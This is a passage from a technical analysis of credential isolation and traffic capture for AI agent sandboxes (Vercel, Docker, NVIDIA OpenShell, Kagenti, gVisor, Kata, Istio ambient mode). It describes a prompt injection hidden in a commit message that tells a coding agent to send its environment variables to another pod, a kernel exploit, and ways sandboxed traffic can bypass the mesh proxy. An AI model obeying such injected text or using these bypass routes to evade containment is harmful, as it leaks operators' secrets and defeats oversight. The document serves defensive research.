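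Vercel puts a firewall on the host. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains that Linux redirects the sandbox's TCP connections and DNS lookups to the firewall, and that code with root access inside the virtual machine can't turn this off. For most HTTPS connections, the firewall reads only the hostname at the start of the handshake and checks it against the sandbox's policy. It decrypts traffic only to hosts for which the customer has set up credentials or request forwarding. Each sandbox has its own certificate authority for this decryption, which Vercel discards when the sandbox stops.

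The firewall adds or replaces the authentication header, so hostile code can't put an attacker's token there. The customer can also limit a credential to certain paths and methods. Tuttle introduces his sample policy as covering a single operation, but it sets no such limits, so a customer who copied it would authenticate every request to that host.

Vercel can also forward requests to a customer-run proxy, which then holds the credentials as a remote gateway. The firewall attaches a signed token that identifies the team, project and sandbox, and the proxy can use it to choose the right API key. Tuttle doesn't say what the firewall does when it can't add a credential.

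*How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy on the outbound network path that can fetch a short-lived token from the customer's own server. If the server fails or returns an invalid reply, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

### Docker's placeholders

Docker's sandboxes use placeholders, which Docker calls sentinels. The sandboxes are mainly for developers who run coding agents on their own computers, and the proxy presumably runs there too, outside the sandbox. Docker describes the scheme in its guide to version 2 of its sandbox kits, the files that configure a sandbox, though it now recommends version 3 for new kits.

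A kit declares which credentials an agent needs and which domains may receive them. The user supplies the secret and must authorise its use. Otherwise, the sandbox starts without the credential, and Docker warns the user if the kit marks it as required. When an agent such as Claude Code logs in to its provider, the proxy intercepts the reply, keeps the real login tokens and gives the sandbox placeholders. The `passthrough` setting turns this off and sends the real tokens into the sandbox.

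Programs find the proxy through environment variables. The agent's user account can become root without a password, so hostile code can clear those variables. The real token stays outside the sandbox, but Docker must also block direct connections to stop the code from sending data elsewhere. A user can check that it does by clearing the variables and trying to reach a forbidden site.

The guide also lists several kinds of network rule that the software accepts but doesn't yet enforce, including rules for address ranges. A rule denying access to 10.0.0.0/8, a range that many private networks use, would have no effect.

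### OpenShell's supervisor

NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents, keeps credentials inside each sandbox, in a program called the supervisor. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor gets its rules and credentials from a central gateway, then starts the agent as a child process with fewer privileges. The agent's ordinary traffic goes through the supervisor's proxy, which checks each request and adds the credential.

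On Kubernetes, the agent and the supervisor share a container, so they are less isolated from each other than an application and its sidecar. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology* listed this "combined" arrangement as the only supported one. The container has several powerful Linux capabilities, including those for system administration, network administration and inspecting other processes. The supervisor needs them to restrict the agent, whose process is supposed to run without them. If hostile code got past the restrictions and became root in the container, it could probably read the GitHub token from the supervisor's memory.

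This position does have advantages. Each supervisor serves one sandbox, so it can't mix up two customers' connections and doesn't hold other sandboxes' secrets. It can also detect which program opened a connection, so it could let only `git` use the GitHub token. This protection is modest, because hostile code may be able to run `git` too.

If the supervisor loses contact with the gateway, it keeps its last working configuration. An outage therefore doesn't stop the agent, but a token or permission that the operator has just withdrawn may stay in use until contact returns.

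NVIDIA is inconsistent about where the credentials are. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* says the gateway injects them, but also says the gateway puts credentials into the sandbox during setup. NVIDIA's product page says the supervisor keeps them "outside the workload", which is true only if the workload means the agent's process and not the container. NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw, a related product, says the proxy is in the gateway's container, so the location may vary between products or versions.

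For Kubernetes, proposed changes in OpenShell's code repository support the technical documentation. In June 2026 the developer TaylorMutch proposed two ways to remove the extra privileges from the agent's container. One proposal, *feat(kubernetes): add sidecar sandbox topology*, would move network enforcement into a sidecar but leave "combined" as the default topology. With the sidecar, the agent's container would have no Linux capabilities, but the supervisor would no longer restrict file access or check which program made a request.

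The other proposal looks more like ambient mode. *feat(kubernetes): WIP node enforcer isolation proof of concept* (TaylorMutch, 2026) adds a privileged program on each node that enters a sandbox's network namespace and installs rules to stop the agent from bypassing the proxy. In a manual test, a direct connection from the sandbox failed as intended. An early version put its rules in the host's namespace because its lookup of the pod's address also matched the host, a mistake similar to the wrong-namespace bug in Istio's agent.

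The node enforcer would move only the network privileges out of the pod. The proxy and its credentials would stay inside, so the enforcer would fill the role of the istio-cni agent but not that of ztunnel. The developer marked the design as a draft that still needed hardening for production. By late September, NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.1.2 included a page on "Isolation Backends", so other arrangements may now be available.

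### Kagenti's mesh and sidecar

Kagenti is a Kubernetes platform for agents. It began at Red Hat and combines ambient mode with sidecars. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of an early version. Ztunnel encrypted the agents' traffic and reset connections from pods in namespaces that weren't authorised to call the agents.

Red Hat cites efficiency as its reason for ambient mode, since a full Envoy in every pod would take memory and processor time from the agents. But Kagenti then added two smaller sidecars to each pod. One fetched a certificate from SPIRE, and the other registered the agent with Keycloak, a login server, so it could get short-lived tokens.

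Kagenti needs these tokens because ztunnel can prove which agent is calling but not which person the agent is working for. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* gives the example of Alice, who logs in and asks an agent to fetch a document. A sidecar called AuthBridge exchanges her login token for a narrower one, which lets the document service see that the agent is acting for her. Red Hat keeps this separate from SPIRE because SPIRE suits long-lived programs that register when an operator deploys them, while users come and go.

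In ambient mode, ztunnel keeps the mesh key out of the pod, but the sidecars partly undo this protection. The SPIRE helper brings another private key into the pod, and AuthBridge handles tokens there. Hostile code may be able to reach that key and the tokens, as it could reach the key in an Istio sidecar.

Kagenti's developers have since moved some of this work out of the pod. According to *AuthBridge*, a central operator program now registers agents with Keycloak. *Security Architecture*, from Alauda, a company that packages Kagenti, lists a mode in which AuthBridge runs as a separate waypoint, though the default is still a sidecar. Kagenti's *Workload Identity and Security* reports a successful test of a waypoint in place of two sidecars. The team hadn't decided whether to adopt it, partly because few of its target OpenShift installations use Istio and a waypoint is complicated to configure.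 For untrusted code, the waypoint is the better choice because it keeps the tokens away from the agent.

### Outside the sandbox, but not shared

| System | Where the API credential is | How it captures traffic | How it identifies the sandbox | Where it opens outside TLS | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell on Kubernetes | In the agent's container | Supervisor routes it to a local proxy | Each sandbox has its own supervisor | Supervisor's proxy | Keeps its last working configuration |
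| Kagenti, default mode | In a sidecar | Through the sidecar, then ztunnel | SPIRE certificate and mesh identity | Sidecar, if enabled | Refuses callers that no policy permits |
| Sandbox0 | Netd, on the node | TPROXY rules | Probably by address | Netd | Blocks the request by default |
| Cloudflare | Worker, on the same machine | Platform intercepts HTTP and HTTPS | Container ID | A process for that sandbox | Depends on the customer's code |
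| Vercel | Firewall, on the host | Host redirects TCP and DNS | Platform's own record | Firewall, for chosen hosts only | Not specified |
| Docker | Proxy outside the sandbox | Environment variables | Not specified | Proxy | Withholds an unauthorised credential |
| Agentgateway waypoint | Remote gateway | Ztunnel | Mesh identity | Waypoint | Requests fail if a network policy blocks other routes |

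In the debate about sidecars, Morgan wanted each workload to have its own proxy, while Jackson and colleagues wanted the proxy out of the application's reach. Cloudflare's TLS process appears to satisfy both, since it runs outside the sandbox and serves only that sandbox. Modal, another sandbox provider, offers something similar. Its *Sandbox Sidecars* describes a credential proxy that runs on the same host as the agent, but in a separate, trusted container that the agent's container can't directly access. These designs use more processes than a single netd or ztunnel, but a flaw in one process doesn't necessarily expose the secrets of every customer on the machine.

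None of these projects cites sidecarless service meshes as its model. Sandbox0 compares netd with phantom tokens, Loganathan starts from the security software on company laptops, and Tuttle presents Vercel's design as a firewall. Cloudflare uses the word "sidecar" but doesn't mention meshes. A proposal for running OpenShell on clusters that forbid privileged pods comes closest, comparing its plan to a mesh whose sidecars work alongside network policies. Kagenti uses ambient mode, but for encryption and identity inside the cluster. By default, it still handles agents' tokens in a sidecar.

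## Does node-level capture work with gVisor and virtual machines?

Keeping a key in a node process such as ztunnel or netd protects it only until an intruder takes over the node, which exposes every key there. An operator can isolate an agent's pod more strongly with gVisor or a virtual machine, but both handle network traffic in ways that probably bypass ambient mode's redirection rules.

### One kernel for every container

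Ordinary containers share the node's Linux kernel. An agent's code and ztunnel both use that kernel for files, memory and network connections. gVisor's developers warn that containers "are not a sandbox." Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* explains that a flaw in the kernel or in the software that runs containers can let code escape and read other tenants' data in memory. In ambient mode, that data could include ztunnel's keys.

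A 2026 kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431 or "Copy Fail", shows how little an attacker may need. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and containers built from the same image layers share those copies. Copy Fail lets any unprivileged program change the in-memory copy of a file that it has permission only to read. Other containers that share the copy then read the altered version, although the file on disk stays the same. According to Red Hat, the original exploit is a 732-byte Python script that works every time on unpatched kernels going back to 2017. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

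An attacker might be able to use such a flaw against ztunnel. If the agent's image and ztunnel's image shared a layer, the agent's code could alter a library that ztunnel loads from that layer. Rust's memory safety wouldn't help, because the attacker's instructions would be part of ztunnel itself.

### What gVisor and Kata Containers add

gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the node's. Its main process, the sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls, so the agent's code has little direct contact with the real kernel.

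Kata Containers gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization features separate that machine from the node. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Red Hat's version is called OpenShift sandboxed containers.

Neither barrier covers services that the code can reach over the network, and ztunnel is one of them. Google Cloud tells operators to protect each of those services separately, because an attacker may break out of the sandbox by exploiting one. In the earlier example, an agent's code had a 2 percent chance of escaping to the node and a 0.5 percent chance of breaking ztunnel. If a stronger sandbox cut the chance of escape to 0.1 percent, the neighbours' risk would fall from about 2.5 percent to 0.6 percent, and ztunnel would account for most of the remaining risk.

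### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes has an open-source project, Agent Sandbox, for running agents behind these barriers. InfoQ's *Open-Source Agent Sandbox Enables Secure Deployment of AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes it as a controller that manages single pods, each with a stable identity and storage that survives restarts. The controller can pause a sandbox, resume it when a network connection returns, and delete it on a schedule.

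In Agent Sandbox, an operator describes a type of sandbox in a SandboxTemplate, and an application requests one with a SandboxClaim. The controller can keep a pool of pods running to save time. Agent Sandbox isolates code with gVisor but can use Kata Containers instead. Google's managed version, GKE Agent Sandbox, is also based on gVisor, according to Cloud Native Now's *Google Extends Kubernetes Service to Safely Run Agentic AI Workloads*.

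The pool complicates mesh identities. Kubernetes fixes a pooled pod's service account when it creates the pod, before anyone knows which customer will use it. Pods waiting in the same pool therefore probably share a service account and a mesh identity. An operator who wants a separate identity for each customer may need a pool for each customer or have to give up the faster start.

### How gVisor's packets leave the pod

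An ordinary container's packets pass through the IP layer of the node's kernel, inside the pod's network namespace, and ambient mode's rules work in that layer. A rule in the kernel's NAT (address translation) table sends outgoing connections to ztunnel's port 15001, and rules in its mangle table send incoming connections to ports 15006 and 15008.

gVisor builds packets in its own network stack, netstack. gVisor's *Networking Guide* and a July 2024 copy of the source code, Debian's *network.go*, give most of this sequence for a new pod:

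1. Kubernetes and Istio prepare the pod's network namespace as usual, with ambient mode's rules and ztunnel's listeners in it.
2. gVisor starts. It copies the IP address and routes from the pod's network interface into netstack, then removes the address from the interface, which also removes the routes.
3. The agent's code opens a connection, and netstack produces complete packets for it.
4. The sentry writes those packets to the interface through a packet socket, which works below the kernel's IP layer.

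The packets never reach the layer where ambient mode's rules apply, so ztunnel probably won't capture them. A call to the payment service would then go out from the pod unencrypted, with the pod's own address and no mesh identity.

Incoming traffic probably bypasses ztunnel too. Linux gives a packet socket its own copy of each arriving packet before the redirection rules apply, so an unencrypted call to the agent would reach netstack without ztunnel checking it. A mesh tunnel to port 15008 would also reach netstack, which would refuse it because nothing is listening there. Ztunnel's rules might catch the kernel's copy of the same packet, but ztunnel probably couldn't complete the connection because the namespace has no address or routes left.

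gVisor has a setting that looks like a remedy. As gVisor's *package config* explains, `reproduce-nat` copies NAT rules from outside the sandbox into netstack, and a related setting does the same for nftables, a newer Linux system for such rules. Netstack could then redirect the agent's connections to port 15001. But a redirected connection goes to localhost, and gVisor's *Networking* specifies that the sandbox has a localhost of its own. Ztunnel is listening outside it, so the connections should fail. The NAT setting also leaves out the mangle table, which has ambient mode's incoming rules. A sidecar has a better chance of working this way because its listener is inside the sandbox.

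Capture is more promising with gVisor's host networking setting, which uses the node's kernel for connections instead of netstack. The pod's address then stays on its interface, and ambient mode's rules should apply as they do to an ordinary container. The gVisor project warns that this setting gives up netstack's security and isolation, so capturing traffic this way would expose more of the kernel to hostile code.

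### Linkerd under gVisor

The only reported test of a mesh with Agent Sandbox and gVisor involves Linkerd, which uses sidecars. In May 2026, ryant reported on Linkerd's forum (*Linkerd with gvisor runtime class*) that the usual setup container couldn't write redirection rules under gVisor because it lacked the network administration capability. ryant then tried Linkerd's network plugin, which writes the rules from outside.

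Before the application starts, Linkerd checks the rules by opening a connection to an outside address and waiting for it to arrive at a local listener. The connection never arrived, so the check failed after ten seconds. Someone responding on Linkerd's behalf reproduced the problem and consulted its maintainers but found no good solution.

Linkerd's rules and proxy differ from Istio's, so this failure doesn't establish what ambient mode would do. But it is what one would expect if netstack's packets bypassed rules in the pod's namespace. Linkerd's test connection also exposed the problem before the application ran. Istio's description of how a pod joins ambient mode mentions no such test, so a pod could start normally while its traffic bypassed ztunnel.

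### How Kata's packets leave the pod

A Kata pod has two network namespaces, which Cilium calls "outer" and "inside". The network plugin creates the outer namespace on the node, and the application runs in the inside namespace, within the virtual machine. Istio's agent would write its rules in the outer namespace, and ztunnel would listen there.

According to Kata Containers' *Networking*, the outer namespace contains the pod's usual interface, `eth0`, and a second one, `tap0_kata`, which connects to the virtual machine. Kata joins them with two Linux traffic control filters. One sends all traffic arriving on `eth0` to the virtual machine, and the other sends all traffic from the virtual machine out through `eth0`.

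These filters also work below the IP layer, so the agent's packets should bypass ambient mode's rules in the outer namespace and be unencrypted when they leave the pod. A mesh tunnel to port 15008 would go straight into the virtual machine, where no ztunnel is listening.

Virtual machines outside Kata have the same problem. libvirt's *Networking*, an older design note by developers working on virtual machines for Kubernetes, explains that service meshes are designed to redirect traffic between sockets on one machine. When the application moves into a virtual machine, the mesh loses access to its sockets. Some systems use a program that ends the guest's connections in the pod's namespace and repeats them through ordinary sockets there. Redirection rules can then work, but each request passes through three network stacks instead of two. The developers were experimenting with a thinner adapter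 to reduce that overhead.

Cilium has a similar limitation. It can choose a service's destination when a program opens a socket, but its documentation advises operators who use Kata to turn this off for pods. Cilium's ordinary network policies don't depend on those sockets, because it can enforce them outside the virtual machine.

Sidecars do work with Kata if they run inside the virtual machine. An old guide from Kata Containers explains how to deploy Istio and Linkerd this way, with a guest kernel that supports the redirection rules. Superuser's *inject workloads with kata containers in istio* reports a successful deployment with Istio. Running the sidecar there puts the agent's key back beside its code. But each Kata pod's key stays in its own virtual machine, so hostile code would have to break the hypervisor to reach another pod's key.

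### What operators should expect

The packet paths suggest these results for a pod that an operator has enrolled in ambient mode:

| How the pod runs | Connections the agent opens | Mesh connections to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Ztunnel captures them | Ztunnel accepts them |
| gVisor, default networking | Leave unencrypted, bypassing ztunnel | Fail |
| gVisor with copied NAT rules | Fail | Fail |
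| gVisor with host networking | Ztunnel probably captures them | Ztunnel probably accepts them |
| Kata, default networking | Leave unencrypted, bypassing ztunnel | Fail |

Only the behaviour of ordinary containers is documented. Istio's *Platform-Specific Prerequisites* lists special requirements for ambient mode on many Kubernetes platforms but mentions neither gVisor nor Kata. Cilium's ztunnel integration also writes its rules in the pod's namespace. It doesn't support environments without iptables, the usual tool for such rules. Cilium's documentation gives "some minimal container runtimes" as an example but doesn't name any.

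A security checklist published by Tenable, *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads*, lists Istio among the features that don't work with Google's gVisor product. The list is partly out of date, since it also marks graphics processors as incompatible, though Google now supports them, and it doesn't distinguish ambient mode from sidecars.

If ztunnel misses the agent's traffic, the agent's key is still safe, but nobody can use it. If the payment service requires an identity, refunds will stop and the operator will notice. Otherwise, the unencrypted calls will go through and everything will appear to work.

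Such failures can go unnoticed. In a bug report for its commercial version of Istio, Red Hat described a failure that had a different cause but would have given the operator as little warning. Pods that started before Istio's network plugin was ready, for example after a node restarted, had no redirection rules and ran outside the mesh's controls until someone restarted them.

Ambient mode originally caught packets after they left the pod. That design might have suited gVisor and Kata better, because their packets leave the pod like any others. Istio later moved the capture rules into the pod and may have lost compatibility with these stronger sandboxes as a result. Vercel's firewall captures traffic outside the virtual machine, as the old design would have done.

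gVisor users have received similar advice. Wu (2024), in *Configuring gVisor to Allowlist Specific IPs for gRPC Communication in Kubernetes*, asked how to limit untrusted code to a few approved addresses. Kevin Krakauer recommended Kubernetes network policies, or rules on the host's end of the pod's network link. He thought Istio could probably do it too, but that its rules were likely to be inside the pod, where malicious code might change them.

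### A test for ambient mode

An operator can answer the question in an afternoon on a test cluster. The test needs three pods with the same image and service account: one ordinary container, one under gVisor and one under Kata. It also needs two services on another node, one with a rule that admits only the test account and one with no rules. All the pods and services must be enrolled in ambient mode.

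1. Call both services from each pod. The ordinary container should reach both. If a sandboxed pod reaches only the service without rules, its traffic is bypassing ztunnel. If it reaches neither, the combination fails closed.
2. Record packets on the host's end of each pod's network link during the calls. Captured traffic goes to port 15008 and is encrypted, while traffic that bypassed ztunnel is readable and goes to the service's own port.
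3. Look for the calls in the log of the ztunnel on the pods' node, with the right identity.
4. Call each pod from another enrolled pod, then from one outside the mesh. A rule on the test pods that requires an identity should block the outside caller.
5. Stop ztunnel on the node and call the services again. Every new call should fail.
6. Remove the ambient label, restart the pods and add the label while they are running. Then repeat the calls.

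Before enrolling a pod, Istio 1.31 checks that a network namespace contains the pod's address. Once a gVisor pod is running, that address has probably moved from the namespace to netstack, so Istio may refuse to enrol the pod even though it would have accepted it at startup.

Checking Istio's settings isn't enough to confirm that it is capturing a pod's traffic. For a new gVisor pod, ztunnel could log that it had started a proxy, and the rules and listeners could be in place on the node, even if no traffic passed through them. Ambient Mesh, a site about ambient mode, describes pods that have Istio's annotation for successful redirection even though redirection isn't working. Like Istio, it recommends listing the rules from a debugging container in the pod. Under gVisor or Kata, that container would probably start inside the sandbox and show the sandbox's own rules, so the operator should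 inspect the outer namespace from the node.

### Red Hat's two attacks

In July 2026, Red Hat tested a different combination, a virtual machine with NVIDIA's OpenShell, a proxy that enforces a network policy and whose supervisor runs beside the agent. Red Hat set up three pods on OpenShift 4.21, its commercial version of Kubernetes: one with only Kata, one with only OpenShell in an ordinary container, and one with OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine. All three used the same image and coding agent, OpenCode, connected to a Gemma model. OpenShell's policy allowed connections only to the model's server.

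The first attack was a prompt injection hidden in the commit message of a harmless-looking code change. It was disguised as a reviewer's checklist and told the agent to read its environment variables, which can include API keys, and send them to another pod. Red Hat assumed the injection had succeeded and ran the command directly in each pod.

For the second attack, Red Hat ran a version of the Copy Fail exploit that tried to overwrite part of a marker file containing the word "INTACT". It then started an ordinary container from the same image on the same node and read the file there. An altered file would show that the exploit in one container had affected another. Red Hat cleared the node's cached files between tests.

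| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to another pod | Data leaked | Proxy blocked it | Proxy blocked it |
| Alter a file that other containers use | File unchanged | Fresh container read the altered file | File unchanged |

Kata let the stolen data out because it doesn't restrict where a pod can connect. OpenShell's proxy refused the connection because the destination wasn't in its policy. OpenShell couldn't stop the kernel exploit, since its restrictions depend on the kernel working correctly. Red Hat adds that such an exploit might alter OpenShell's own program in memory.

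These results support using both kinds of protection, but Red Hat chose one attack to suit each product. A Kubernetes network policy that allowed traffic only to the model's server should have stopped the leak from the Kata pod without OpenShell. Red Hat argues that blocking the kernel interface behind Copy Fail would break TLS libraries, but most of these libraries do their own cryptography by default, so blocking it may be more practical than Red Hat suggests.

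The test also provides little evidence about the strength of the virtual machine. The exploit failed in the Kata pods because of how Kata shares files with the guest, so the attacker never took over the guest's kernel or tried to break through the hypervisor. Red Hat labelled the OpenShell-only result "HOST COMPROMISED", but it didn't show that the attacker could take over the whole node. It showed that the attacker could alter a file another container used, which is still serious.

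Red Hat published no measurements of how the combination affects speed, memory use or start-up time, despite the words "benchmark data" in its title. Operators will have to measure this with their own agents. Google Cloud advises that programs making many small system calls may need larger or additional nodes under gVisor. Coding agents that install packages and compile software could well be such programs.

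The combined pod also leaves the agent's credentials vulnerable, because OpenShell's supervisor runs inside the virtual machine and shares the guest's kernel with the agent. An exploit of that kernel could expose the GitHub token in the supervisor's memory without reaching the node. To protect the token as well as the neighbours, the operator would have to put the credential holder outside the virtual machine and capture the agent's traffic there too.
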